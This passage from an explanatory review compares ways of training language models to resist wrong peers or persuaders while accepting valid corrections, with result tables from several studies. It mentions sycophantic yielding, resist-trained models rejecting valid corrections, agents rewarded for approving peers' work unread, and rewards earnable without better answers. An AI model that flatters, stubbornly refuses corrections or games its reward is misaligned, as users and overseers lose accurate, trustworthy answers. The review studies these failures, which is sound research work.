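| Question | Which planet has the shortest day? | Which planet has the most known moons? |
| Model's answer alone | Jupiter (correct) | Jupiter (incorrect) |
| Answer from all four peers | Venus | Saturn |
| Preferred response | Jupiter | Saturn |
| Rejected response | Venus | Jupiter |

Let x be the prompt, including the peers' answers, y⁺ the preferred response and y⁻ the rejected one. DPO adjusts the model to reduce this loss:

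> loss = −log σ( β × [ log( π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x) ) − log( π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x) ) ] )

Here π is the probability that the model in training gives a response, and π₀ is the probability from a frozen copy made before training. The function σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as training raises the probability of the preferred response relative to that of the rejected one. The constant β controls how far the model can move from the frozen copy before further changes do little to reduce the loss.

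Suppose the model, after seeing four peers choose Venus, answers Jupiter 20% of the time and Venus 70%. At the start of training, the model and its copy are identical, so the bracket is zero and the loss is 0.69. If training changes the rates to 60% and 30%, the bracket rises to 1.95 and, with β at 0.1, the loss falls to 0.60. The second pair works the same way, except that training makes Saturn more likely relative to Jupiter.

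The formula doesn't include the reason a response is preferred. A model can satisfy the pairs that favor resisting by always keeping its own answer, and the pairs that favor accepting by always adopting the peers' answer. In an even mixture, each rule fails on half the pairs, so the model has to use something that differs between the two cases, ideally its own knowledge of the subject. It might also learn a shortcut, such as relying on writing style if the wrong peers in the data write differently from the right ones.

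### Persuasion-Balanced Training

Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, compared these mixtures directly, using a single conversation partner. They created the data by having Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B discuss trivia questions for up to four turns. The models gave their first answers independently, because otherwise the second model usually copied the first.

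At each later turn, the speaker wrote several alternative replies under different instructions. Some instructions were to persuade its partner through logic, emotion or a show of expertise, and others were to hold firm or defer. Each reply started a new branch, so one question produced a tree of possible conversations.

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues gave each reply one point if its answer was correct, plus all the points earned by the replies that followed from it. They then paired alternative replies to the same message and preferred the one with the higher score. A reply that only says "I disagree" could therefore be preferred if it led to more correct answers later.

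In *Persuasion-Balanced Training*, some examples of resisting were discarded because they outnumbered the examples of accepting. This method was compared with training on only one kind of example. In each case, the model was first trained to imitate the preferred replies and then trained with direct preference optimization (DPO).

In the main test, each model entered a prepared conversation that already contained an answer, and its partner then argued for a different one. The table shows how often each model ended with the correct answer.

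| Model | Partner | Untrained | Accept-only | Resist-only | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Wrong | 25.3% | 20.9% | 64.7% | 53.0% |
| Mistral 7B | Right | 65.6% | 62.6% | 22.4% | 59.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Wrong | 27.1% | 27.6% | 54.7% | 61.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Right | 59.2% | 57.4% | 19.4% | 60.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Wrong | 54.5% | 41.7% | 50.7% | 80.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Right | 61.5% | 66.2% | 13.7% | 68.7% |

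Resist-only training lowered each model's score by 40 points or more when the partner was right. It also failed to improve the 70B model's score when the partner was wrong, perhaps because some training runs produced a model that refused to answer questions. Balanced training raised scores by 26 to 35 points when the partner was wrong and changed them by between −6 and +7 points when the partner was right. In signal detection terms, the 70B model's discrimination rose from about 0.41 to 1.34. None of the immediate-answer prompts on Hussain and Nielbo's trade-off line produced a similar improvement.

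However, the balanced models may have improved by ignoring the conversation and answering from memory, rather than by making better use of the partner's message. Averaged over right and wrong partners, they scored 56.1%, 61.0% and 74.6%, close to the 53.5%, 61.6% and 73.1% that the untrained models scored on trivia questions with no partner. A model answering from memory would produce nearly the same pattern, since the wrong answer it had to abandon came from the prepared conversation rather than from its own knowledge. The two tests used different questions, so the match could be a coincidence. Removing the partner's last message and asking the question again would help show whether the models use that message.

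Stengel-Eskin and colleagues offer a more favorable explanation. They could predict with 96% accuracy whether the balanced 8B model would switch answers. The only significant predictors were the probabilities the model assigned to the two competing answers, not how confident each speaker sounded. Choosing the more plausible of two answers is a sensible rule, and it could work even when the model would not have thought of the right answer alone. But if the probabilities were calculated with the conversation still in the input, they are close to the model's final answer, so using them to predict the switch explains little.

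Balanced training also protected the 70B model against a user who said "I don't think so. Are you sure?" Before training, this challenge reduced its accuracy from 73.1% to 40.1%. After training, its accuracy stayed at about 73%. The smaller models became less accurate before any challenge. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, fell from 61.6% to 54.7%.

The researchers also paired the 70B model with an untrained 8B model in live debates. Without training, the result depended on which model spoke first. Both models began with independent answers, so the first speaker was also the first to respond to its partner's answer and be swayed by it. When the stronger model went first, the weaker one often made its answers worse. The difference in accuracy between the two speaking orders was 82% of the gap between the models' solo accuracies, and balanced training of the 70B model reduced this to 18%. Average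 team accuracy rose from 71.7% to 74.2%. On a set of commonsense questions unlike the training data, the difference between the two orders shrank from 5.3 points to 0.8.

Some of the team's improvement may come from more insistent arguing, because the training data also rewarded successful persuasion. In 11 of 20 conversations that Stengel-Eskin and colleagues examined, the trained model persisted by repeating itself. Because the teams had only two members, the experiment could not test how the model would respond to a majority.

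### Knowledge and safety questions

Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, applied a similar idea to two different kinds of question. Their test, DuET-PD, uses 1,300 professional-level questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, and 946 questions from SALAD-Bench, in which the correct option is the safe one. A single persuader argues for a wrong option if the model's first answer was right, and for the right option if it was wrong. The persuader makes three attempts, using techniques such as evidence, appeals to authority or emotion, and repetition.

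Tan and colleagues used half of the questions to train Llama 3.1 8B with DPO. Their *Resist* dataset has 24,486 pairs in which the persuader is wrong. In some, a written refutation is preferred over the model's original reply, and in others, the correct option is preferred over the wrong one. In a further 1,124 pairs, the preferred response is a correct answer given without any pressure. The *Holistic* dataset adds 22,722 pairs in which the persuader is right and the preferred response accepts the correction.

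The table gives the results on the other half of the questions. The "cautious prompt" is an instruction to accept correct information and avoid being swayed by incorrect information.

| Questions | Version | Accuracy alone | Accuracy after misleading persuasion | Accuracy after corrective persuasion | Resistance | Receptivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Untrained | 37.4% | 1.3% | 99.2% | 3.4% | 98.7% |
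| MMLU-Pro | Cautious prompt | 37.4% | 2.0% | 99.1% | 5.2% | 98.6% |
| MMLU-Pro | Resist | 36.5% | 34.1% | 45.6% | 93.4% | 14.4% |
| MMLU-Pro | Holistic | 37.5% | 9.9% | 93.4% | 26.5% | 89.4% |
| SALAD-Bench | Untrained | 72.0% | 4.2% | 92.1% | 5.8% | 71.7% |
| SALAD-Bench | Cautious prompt | 72.0% | 13.7% | 96.5% | 19.0% | 87.3% |
| SALAD-Bench | Resist | 90.0% | 89.4% | 90.2% | 99.3% | 1.2% |
| SALAD-Bench | Holistic | 89.0% | 76.5% | 96.7% | 86.0% | 70.3% |

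The accuracy columns count all questions, including those the model got wrong at the start. Misleading persuasion can only lower accuracy, so the Holistic model could have scored at most 37.5% on MMLU-Pro. It scored 9.9%, which means it kept about a quarter of its correct answers.

As expected from its training data, the resist-trained model almost never changed a safety answer, whether the persuader was right or wrong. Holistic training did much better on safety questions, raising discrimination from about −1.0 to 1.6. On MMLU-Pro, it raised discrimination only from 0.41 to 0.62, barely above the 0.57 that the cautious prompt achieved without training.

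The difference is probably that the model can judge the options more reliably on safety questions. There, a misleading persuader argues for a harmful option, and the model can often identify the harm from the option itself. Training also raised the model's unaided accuracy on these questions by 17 points. On MMLU-Pro, the model answered correctly on its own only 37% of the time, so it often had little basis for deciding who was right. This fits Hu's argument that selective revision depends on recognizing whether the first answer was correct.

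More data did not improve the model's judgment. With a fifth of the Holistic dataset, discrimination was about 1.8 on safety questions and 0.8 on MMLU-Pro, slightly higher than with the full set. The remaining data mainly made the model more reluctant to change its answer. Tan and colleagues report no margins of error for these rates, so the small decline in discrimination could be due to chance. Even so, a developer might get most of the benefit from far fewer examples.

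Ma and colleagues show that training on both kinds of example does not always work. They trained four models with DPO to resist a user's unsupported challenge, to use a reference note supporting the right answer, or to do both. On a fact-checking dataset, Llama 3.1 8B trained only to resist gave in 32.9 points less often, but it also used the notes 53.7 points less often. Training it to do both made it give in 26.4 points less often and left its use of the notes almost unchanged.

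Across four models and four datasets, however, joint training improved both behaviors in only nine of the 16 combinations. It failed most often in Qwen3 8B, which had rarely given in before training. On a set of numerical problems, it raised the rate at which Llama 3.1 8B gave in by 11.1 points.

### Training only against wrong persuaders

In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (Huang, Kwak and An, 2026), a single persuader tried for up to four turns to talk models out of correct yes-or-no answers about general facts, medical research and hate speech. The researchers collected cases in which this had worked, fine-tuned each of six models on 400 such cases, and held back 100 for testing. The training examples identified the persuader's tactics and kept the correct answer.

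The table compares this training with a system prompt that told models to keep correct answers despite persuasive arguments. The scores are averages over the three subjects and several styles of persuasion.

| Model | No intervention | Prompt | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 60.1% | 95.0% | 98.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 35.7% | 72.1% | 79.3% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 33.1% | 59.5% | 63.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 39.2% | 41.8% | 41.4% |
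| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.1% | 39.2% | 13.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9.1% | 24.5% | 11.5% |

Fine-tuning GPT-4o mini gave the best score, but the prompt alone produced most of the gain. For both Llama models, the prompt worked much better than training, which had almost no effect. Huang and colleagues suggest that differences in earlier training or architecture may explain this, or that 400 examples were too few. The training method could also explain the difference, because they trained GPT-4o mini through OpenAI's own service and the other models with a method that updates only a small set of added weights.

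The scores slightly overstate resistance because they count every question on which persuasion did not turn a right answer into a wrong one, including questions the model missed before persuasion. After training, Llama 3.2 3B answered 92.1% of questions correctly before persuasion, so its score of 11.5% means it kept only about 4% of its correct answers.

Huang and colleagues also asked models to give a confidence score from 0 to 5 with each answer. This lowered resistance in 12 of 18 combinations of model and subject, although repeatedly expressing an attitude can strengthen it in people. GPT-4o mini lost 18.7 points on average before fine-tuning, but its fine-tuned version stayed at 98.7%. Mistral 7B gained on two of the three subjects before fine-tuning, but its fine-tuned version fell from 79.3% to 51.2% when it had to state its confidence, which suggests that a defense that works under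 one output format can fail under another.

The main results don't include a test in which the persuader was right, so GPT-4o mini may have scored 98.6% by rejecting corrections whether or not they were valid. Tan and colleagues' Resist model scored similarly on safety questions while rejecting nearly every valid correction.

### Training a model to ignore the cue

Another approach trains models to treat the other person's opinion as irrelevant. In an early version, Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models on synthetic examples in which a user's opinion was unrelated to whether a claim was true. The models were trained to give the correct label, so they could still agree with a user who happened to be right. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) notes that this study and similar ones mostly counted how often models abandoned correct answers, which leaves the effect on valid corrections unclear.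 Ma and colleagues tried supervised fine-tuning in this style and again found a trade-off between resisting pressure and using evidence.

In *consistency training*, the developer records the model's response to a plain question, adds a cue such as "I think the answer is B", and trains the model to give its original response. This does not require knowing the correct answer. Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, tested the method on GPT-3.5 Turbo with cues from a single user. Before training, the model chose a wrong option 23 percentage points more often when a cue pointed to it. Training cut this gap to 3 points, an 86% reduction. A control model trained on its own answers without cues still had a gap of 16 points.

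The effect partly carried over to eight other kinds of bias, reducing their average from 43 points to 27. Apart from a bias caused by the order of the options, the effect was weakest when the prompt contained an argument for a wrong answer, where bias fell from 67 points to 59. This is a concern for groups of models because their members usually explain their answers.

Consistency training also teaches the model to ignore peers who are right. In the question about moons, the model answers Jupiter when asked alone, and four peers correctly answer Saturn. Consistency training would use Jupiter as the target, which is the rejected response in the balanced DPO pair. A model that learned this target perfectly would have 100% resistance and zero receptivity. Chua and colleagues pointed their training cues at random options, so ignoring the cues was reasonable, but the answers of peers who are right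 more often than chance are informative.

*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) compared this method, which trains the model's output to resemble its output without the cue, with one that does the same for its internal activity. Both worked about equally well against a single user's wrong suggestion. Training on outputs raised the share of cases in which Gemma 3 27B avoided the suggestion from 67.8% to 79.5%, and in Gemini 2.5 Flash from 86.0% to 89.2%. A DPO version, which trained the model to prefer its response without the cue over its response with the cue, lowered Gemini's result to 73.0%.

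Neither study measured what happened when the user was right, though Irpan and colleagues warn that their models "might mis-generalize by ignoring too much information". *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026), which introduced a reward-based version, also used only cues that pointed to wrong options.

Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, tested whether consistency training also makes models ignore correct cues. They trained Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B with four consistency methods, again using single cues rather than groups. For questions that a model got wrong without a cue, they added a cue to either the right answer or a different wrong one. Before training, the models followed both kinds of cue more than half the time. After training, they followed both far less often, and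 the two rates fell by similar amounts. Across the four methods, the drop for correct cues minus the drop for wrong cues ranged from −2 to +7 percentage points.

The protection also depended on where the cue appeared. All the training cues came before the question. In one comparison that matched cues for initial strength, the internal-activity method removed 82% of harmful cue-following in Llama when the cue came before the answer options, but only 17% when it came after them. False-majority prompts usually list the peers' answers after the options, where the protection was weaker. Chua and colleagues' original recipe varied the cue's position during training, which may avoid part of this problem.

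Gupta and colleagues also tried to fix this by making the training target depend on whether the cue was correct, but that mostly weakened the protection without making it selective. It is unclear why balanced examples worked better in Persuasion-Balanced Training and on DuET-PD's safety questions. Those studies used DPO, which lowers the probability of the rejected response and raises that of the preferred response relative to it, and their persuaders gave arguments that the model could evaluate. A model given only a suggestion has to rely on its own knowledge, and a small model that got the question wrong has little relevant knowledge.

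### From one persuader to a majority

A search of the 2026 literature found no study designed to train a model with SFT or DPO and test it against both right and wrong majorities. The one exception is a supervised baseline in KAIROS, a benchmark of simulated peers used mainly for reinforcement learning. *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026) has the related goal of helping agents take in useful contributions from peers while filtering out misleading ones.

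Results with one persuader could overstate or understate a model's resistance to a false majority. A model trained to answer arguments may not have learned how to respond to four peers who simply name an option. But a model that has learned to compare the plausibility of two answers could resist a false majority without any group training. That model might also give too little weight to a majority of independent, reliable peers, because its training never showed that several such peers are better evidence than one.

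Researchers could test this inexpensively by running the existing resist-only and balanced versions of Llama 3.1 70B through Hussain and Nielbo's two-sided test, varying the number of peers and whether the prompt describes them as independent or as copies of one model. They could also have a model without this fine-tuning answer the same questions alone, to measure how much of any improvement came from using the group's answers well and how much from ignoring them.

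## Reinforcement learning with peer answers in the prompt

Reinforcement learning can reward a model for its final answer alone. If peers in the training prompts are sometimes right and sometimes wrong, this training could strengthen reasoning that distinguishes good peer answers from bad ones, but it could also strengthen a cruder habit that gets nearly as much reward. KAIROS, a benchmark with its own training set, provides the most detailed comparison so far.

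### What a reward for the right answer can teach

Most of this work uses *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), which Zhihong Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024. The model writes several responses to the same prompt, and a scoring rule gives each one a reward r. GRPO compares that reward with the group's average μ and standard deviation σ:

> advantage = (r − μ) / σ

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

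Suppose four peers wrongly say that Venus has the shortest day, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Of eight sampled responses, two say Jupiter and six say Venus. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each Jupiter response has an advantage of +1.73 and each Venus response has −0.58. On another question, the peers correctly say that Saturn has the most known moons, and six of the eight responses agree. Each of those six has an advantage of +0.58, and each of the two that kept the model's own wrong answer has −1.73. The same reward rule therefore favors resisting the peers when they are wrong and accepting their answer when they are right.

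If all eight responses are the same, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. A model that always follows its peers therefore produces no examples of resistance for GRPO to reinforce.

The mix of correct and incorrect peer answers in training determines whether a model earns more reward by judging when to follow them. For example, a model might answer 60% of the training questions correctly on its own, with peers who are right on half of them, regardless of whether the model is. It would then earn an average reward of 0.6 by never changing its answer, 0.5 by always following the peers, and 0.8 by choosing the right answer whenever either side has it. If the peers were always wrong, perfect judgment would earn 0.6, the same as never changing its answer. A model can also earn more by getting better at the questions, and the reward does not distinguish that from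 better use of peers.

### A quiz built around each model

Song, Pala and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Rapport Bias of Large Language Models*, built KAIROS, a simulated quiz that adapts to the model taking it. They first sample the model's answers to a question without peers to find its usual answer, and they estimate its confidence from how much the samples vary. They then write a history of four earlier rounds in which the peers agreed with the model between 0% and 100% of the time, a share they call *rapport*. In the current round, three to six scripted peers either support or oppose the model's answer.

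Opposition from peers can be easy or hard, depending on how likely the model itself found the answer they give. When the untrained Qwen2.5 14B had answered incorrectly on its own, it reached the right answer about 70% of the time under easy opposition but only 14% under hard opposition with full rapport. In these cases, the peers were therefore probably giving the right answer under easy opposition and another wrong answer under hard opposition.

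Rapport measures agreement with the model, not accuracy, so a peer who had shared all of the model's mistakes would have full rapport. Higher rapport still made peers more persuasive, mostly when they were wrong. As rapport rose from 0% to 100% under easy opposition, Qwen2.5 14B's resistance fell from 73.6% to 51.2%, while the share of wrong answers it corrected rose only from 67.1% to 72.5%. In signal detection terms, the threshold for yielding fell from about 0.09 to −0.28 and discrimination from 1.07 to 0.63.

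The test has 3,000 multiple-choice questions from nine datasets covering reasoning, knowledge, common sense and creativity. The 10,000 training questions cover similar areas but come from other datasets. Song and colleagues report accuracy without peers, accuracy with peers, and the change between them, which they treat as robustness. They also report resistance and *utility*, their term for receptivity. They average these two measures over all peers, including supportive ones, so the results are not directly comparable with the rates from false-majority tests.

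### Prompts, imitation and reward compared

Song and colleagues tested versions of the persona and reflection prompts, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on correct answers with peer answers in the prompt, and several forms of GRPO. The table gives accuracy with peer answers present, averaged over the nine datasets. The GRPO column gives results for the best GRPO set-up.

| Model | Untrained | Persona | Reflection | SFT | GRPO |
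|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 48.8% | 47.9% | 47.3% | 47.1% | 57.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 52.3% | 54.1% | 55.3% | 44.0% | 65.5% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 58.4% | 62.5% | 59.2% | 48.8% | 71.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 43.8% | 44.7% | 38.4% | 39.3% | 51.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.5% | 53.0% | 40.6% | 42.1% | 57.3% |
| Average with peers | 51.2% | 52.4% | 48.2% | 44.3% | 60.7% |
| Average alone | 55.0% | 59.9% | 55.0% | 53.3% | 65.6% |

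Models trained with GRPO were more accurate than those trained with SFT, by 12.3 percentage points when answering alone and 16.4 points when shown peer answers. SFT is a weak baseline, however, because it made the models less accurate with peer answers than they were before training. Compared with the untrained models, GRPO raised accuracy by 10.6 points without peer answers and 9.5 points with them.

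SFT mostly made the models follow their peers more. Resistance fell by about 16 points and utility rose by about 7. Under easy opposition, Llama 3.2 3B went from correcting 44.1% of its wrong answers to correcting 94.5%, but a model that follows its peers this readily also gives up right answers.

The persona prompt raised accuracy by five points without peers but by only one with them. Reflection, which Song and colleagues applied only when peers were present, lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy by 12 points and raised Qwen2.5 7B's by three. Larger models responded better to prompting. In models with more than 32 billion parameters, the persona prompt turned an average relative loss of 3.6% with peers present into a gain of 0.1%, but in smaller models it increased the loss from 5.7% to 11.3%.

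### Which parts of the training mattered

Song and colleagues varied whether the training prompts contained peer answers. They also varied the system prompt, instructing the model either to think before answering (the plain prompt) or to argue with itself in several labeled voices, such as a curious one and a skeptical one (the debating prompt). The outcome reward depends on the final answer. The debating reward adds points for using the required format, having distinct voices and switching between them, so a model can earn part of it without answering any better.

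| Training | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with peers | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0% | 51.2% | −3.8 |
| Peers, plain prompt, outcome reward | 65.6% | 60.7% | −4.9 |
| No peers, plain prompt, outcome reward | 67.0% | 56.7% | −10.3 |
| Peers, debating prompt and reward | 61.7% | 57.0% | −4.7 |
| No peers, debating prompt and reward | 61.9% | 53.4% | −8.5 |

Under either reward, including peer answers in training reduced accuracy only slightly when the model answered alone and raised it by about four points when peers were present. The debating version was less accurate throughout. The prompt and the reward always change together in the detailed results, so these results do not show which was responsible.

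One data filter kept questions where the model had low confidence, and another kept questions it tended to get wrong. For the three Qwen models trained with the outcome reward, both filters kept accuracy without peer answers within about a point of the unfiltered 69.5%. With peer answers in the prompt, accuracy fell from 65.0% without filtering to 56.5% with the confidence filter and 50.8% with the correctness filter.

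A likely reason is that the filters removed the questions on which the model is rewarded for keeping its answer. A model trained mainly on questions it gets wrong has few correct answers to defend, so it rarely loses reward by following its peers. This would be the opposite of resist-only training, with a one-sided set of questions teaching the model to yield. Song and colleagues did not test this explanation, but counting harmful and beneficial revisions separately for the filtered models would test it.

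### Whether robustness fell

Descriptions of the project differ on how training affects robustness. The abstract on the code page, declare-lab's *KAIROS*, reports that the best GRPO set-up makes models less robust than untrained ones. The conference paper's abstract reports that carefully configured GRPO improves robustness in smaller models. Song and colleagues have also said that training with peers keeps robustness about the same.

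Across the nine datasets, GRPO training did not seem to reduce the loss caused by peer answers and may have slightly increased it. Untrained models lost 3.8 points when peer answers appeared in the prompt, and the best GRPO models lost 4.9, a difference small enough to be chance. The loss shrank in Qwen2.5 7B and 14B and grew in the other three models. Qwen2.5 3B went from gaining 0.8 points to losing 3.8.

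One summary table in the 2025 version of the results wrongly shows a smaller average relative loss after GRPO with peers (7.3%) than before training (7.7%). Its row for the untrained Llama 3.1 8B contains that model's results with the persona prompt. With the correct figures, the average loss before training is 6.6%.

Robustness in this sense is also a poor goal by itself. A model that becomes much better at answering alone and somewhat better with peers scores as less robust, though it gives more correct answers in both conditions. Resistance and utility say more, because together with p, the accuracy alone, they determine the accuracy with peers:

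> accuracy with peers = p × resistance + (1 − p) × utility

Song and colleagues report that GRPO returned resistance to within one point of the untrained level while improving utility. Reported resistance ranges from 64% to 74% across model sizes. If it was 70% both before and after training, the average accuracies imply that utility rose from about 28% to 43%. This would mean that GRPO helped the models fix more mistakes without making them more stubborn.

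However, the two rates are measured on different questions before and after training. A model that has learned to answer more questions correctly on its own has more correct answers to keep, some of them easily overturned, and the questions it still gets wrong are harder. Holding resistance steady over the larger set of correct answers may be a real improvement.

### Better answers or better use of peers

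GRPO on plain questions raised accuracy with peer answers in the prompt from 51.2% to 56.7%, while GRPO with peer answers in the training prompts raised it to 60.7%. By this comparison, a little over half of the 9.5-point gain came from better question answering, and the other four points came from practice with peer answers.

Some of the improvement in question answering may come simply from allowing the models to reason before answering. The KAIROS test prompt calls for an answer "without any other information", whereas the plain GRPO prompt calls for reasoning first. On competition-style mathematics problems from MATH-500, the five models averaged 31.7% without peer answers before training and 60.5% after it. The persona prompt raised Qwen2.5 3B from 32.1% to 63.4% on the same problems without any training, so the ability was largely present beforehand. A fair baseline would give the untrained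 models the same instruction and space to reason, both with and without peer answers.

On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, training lowered the models' average accuracy with peer answers in the prompt from 67.1% to 58.0%, while on MATH-500 it raised accuracy from 35.1% to 57.7%. A single average therefore hides a substantial loss on one kind of question. This difference resembles Hussain and Nielbo's finding that reasoning improves the use of peer answers mainly where a model can work out the answer.

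All five trained models still did better alone than with peers. The highest accuracy on KAIROS, 67.0%, comes from training the model on plain questions and never showing it the peers' answers. The scripted peers are unusually unhelpful because they oppose a model whether or not it is right, so this result doesn't show that real peers would be useless. Still, the training fell well short of perfect judgment, since a model that ignored its peers whenever they were wrong would lose no accuracy by seeing their answers.

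### When one peer is always right

*Epistemic Context Learning* shows the effect of leaving an important case out of a training mixture. The researchers trained small models with GRPO and an outcome reward on questions answered by two peers, one always right and one always wrong. Five earlier rounds in the prompt showed which peer was right. The researchers changed the peers at test time. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5 3B, which scored about 64% on both subjects after the same training without peers.

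| Peers at test time | Mathematics, answers only | Mathematics, with reasoning | Code, answers only | Code, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 73.0% | 86.5% | 75.7% | 86.5% |
| Reliable peer wrong, unreliable peer right | 62.2% | 81.1% | 67.6% | 89.2% |
| Both wrong | 5.4% | 48.7% | 12.2% | 32.4% |

Reversing the peers' reliability made little difference when they showed their reasoning. The model judged the current answers and largely ignored the peers' track records. When both peers were wrong, accuracy fell sharply, to 5.4% in the worst case. Always adopting one of the two answers works if one of them is always right, and the reward never penalized doing so. The researchers give no results for untrained models with two wrong peers, so it is unknown how much training contributed to the drop. The percentages also suggest that the mathematics test had only 37 questions.

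In their remedy, the model first sees only the history and writes a profile of each peer, then uses the profiles to answer the current question. One version adds a separate reward for naming the most reliable peer. With answers only, this raised Qwen2.5 3B's score from 73.0% to 81.1% in mathematics and from 75.7% to 89.2% in code. When the model saw everything at once, the same reward lowered the mathematics score to 62.2%. The researchers found that the model was guessing the reliable peer from the current answers instead of the history.

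In a harder test, three of four peers argued for wrong answers and the fourth was always right, which is close to a false majority with a single truthful dissenter. The table gives accuracy when the peers showed only their answers. All the models were trained with GRPO, and only those in the last two columns use the peers' history.

| Model and questions | No peers | Peers, no history | Profiles, outcome reward | Profiles, added reward |
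|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, MMLU-Pro | 70.0% | 70.0% | 85.6% | 82.2% |
| Qwen3 8B, MMLU-Pro | 71.1% | 71.1% | 77.8% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3 4B, GPQA | 55.0% | 47.5% | 60.0% | 67.5% |
| Qwen3 8B, GPQA | 52.5% | 45.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |

In three of the four rows, models given profiles gained from a group that was mostly wrong, which did not happen with the immediate-answer prompts. The added reward was not consistently better than the outcome reward. One answer is worth 1.1 points on the 90 MMLU-Pro questions and 2.5 points on the 40 GPQA questions, so the smaller differences mean little.

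The method has a model judge the source of an answer instead of the answer itself, which is useful when the model lacks the knowledge to check the answer. Like any reputation system, it is vulnerable when a trusted source is wrong. Gemini 3 Flash, which used the profiles without further training, lost more than 40% when the trusted peer was wrong. The four-peer tests always included a reliable peer, so they don't show how a trained model would handle a unanimous false majority.

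### Other things to reward

*The Majority is not always right* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to teach a 1.7-billion-parameter model, AggLM, to read several candidate solutions and produce a final one. The training sets mix "easy" examples, in which the majority's answer is right, with "hard" ones, in which it is wrong. On four sets of competition mathematics problems, AggLM beat both majority voting and the same model without this training by three to seven points.

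This is good evidence that outcome rewards can help a model find a correct minority answer. However, the model sees full solutions that it can check, and it has no earlier answer of its own to keep or change. The overall scores also don't separate cases where it chose a correct minority answer from those where it rejected a correct majority answer.

*Group Perspective Matters* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a program separate from the language models. Before each round of a debate, the program chooses which peers' responses each model sees, based partly on the models' uncertainty. This could block harmful answers without making any model less likely to change its answer, but the models would be no better at judging the responses they see.

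Outcome rewards also encourage agents to trust competent peers. *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studied pairs of agents that were supposed to approve each other's work only after reading its complete log. If a reward depends on whether the approved work was correct, approving it unread is rewarded on average whenever the peer is right more than half the time, and these peers were right in 87% of cases. Luo and colleagues instead penalized any approval without the log and gave the highest reward for a correct verdict based on it. Episodes in which both agents approved unread work fell from 65.0% to 1.0%. Where the log could be sent, approvals backed by it rose from 40.5% to 50.5% of verdicts, so the agents had not just learned to refuse. The reward worked because a program could check whether the log had arrived, and a prompt that only lists peer answers contains nothing comparable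 to check.

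## Anti-conformity instructions in live groups of models

In most false-majority tests, the experimenter decides what the peers answer. In a *multi-agent debate*, the peers are other models or copies of the same model. Each model first answers alone, then reads the others' answers, usually with their reasoning, and answers again. After one or more rounds, the system takes the most common answer as the group's.

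Unlike scripted peers, the peers in a live group make the mistakes that real models make and argue for their answers, and an agent that gives in during one round joins the majority that the others see in the next. However, the experimenter doesn't control how many peers are wrong or how persuasive they are, and an agent may change its answer because of its peers, because it had to answer a second time, or by chance.

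### Voting without a debate

A debate is only worth running if it beats a vote on the agents' first answers, which takes much less computation. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared the two using groups of five identical agents on seven sets of questions.

| Procedure | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent alone | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote on first answers | 76.9% | 72.4% |
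| Vote after two rounds of debate | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Vote after five rounds of debate | 70.5% | 67.6% |

One set of simple arithmetic problems exaggerates the gap between voting and debate. On that set, a vote over Qwen's first answers was 99% accurate, but accuracy fell to 76% after two rounds of debate. On the other six sets, Qwen averaged about 73% with either method. For Llama, voting stayed about 2.5 points ahead even without the arithmetic set.

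Choi and colleagues explain the result with a model in which an agent's belief works like an urn of colored balls. Suppose that 6 of an agent's 10 balls stand for the right answer, and that each peer's answer adds one ball. Four peers who are each right 60% of the time add 2.4 right balls on average, which makes 8.4 out of 14, still 60%. The expected belief in the right answer therefore never changes, which makes the belief a *martingale*. The model leaves out the ability to recognize a good argument, which debate is supposed to use.

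Later comparisons of debate and voting had mixed results. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026), a plain vote beat five rounds of debate among five Qwen2.5 7B agents on five of eight datasets. *Beyond Solo and Consistency* (2026) gives the best evidence for debate. It combined a Grok, a GPT and a Mistral model and gave the voting methods extra samples until their cost matched. One debate method, CPP, beat every voting method on every benchmark.

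### Separating conformity from other changes

Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, measured how often agents change their answers without seeing any peers' answers. Five copies of GPT-4o answered 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro. The copies disagreed on 1,048 questions, of which the analysis covers 1,040, giving 5,200 agent-question pairs. Each agent then answered again under three separate conditions, each time starting from the same first answer. In the first condition it saw only its own earlier answer, in the second it also saw the four peers' answers, and in the third it also saw their reasoning.

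Agents changed their answers 37.0% of the time when they had no peers, 46.9% when they saw peers' answers, and 50.6% when they also saw the peers' reasoning. More than half of the changes made after seeing peers' answers came from agents that also changed their answers when they had no peers.

Hao and colleagues therefore count a change as *strict conformity* only if the agent kept its answer without peers but switched to a peer's answer after seeing their choices. This happened in 29.3% of the 3,277 stable cases. The table shows the direction of each kind of change.

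| Kind of change | Total | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
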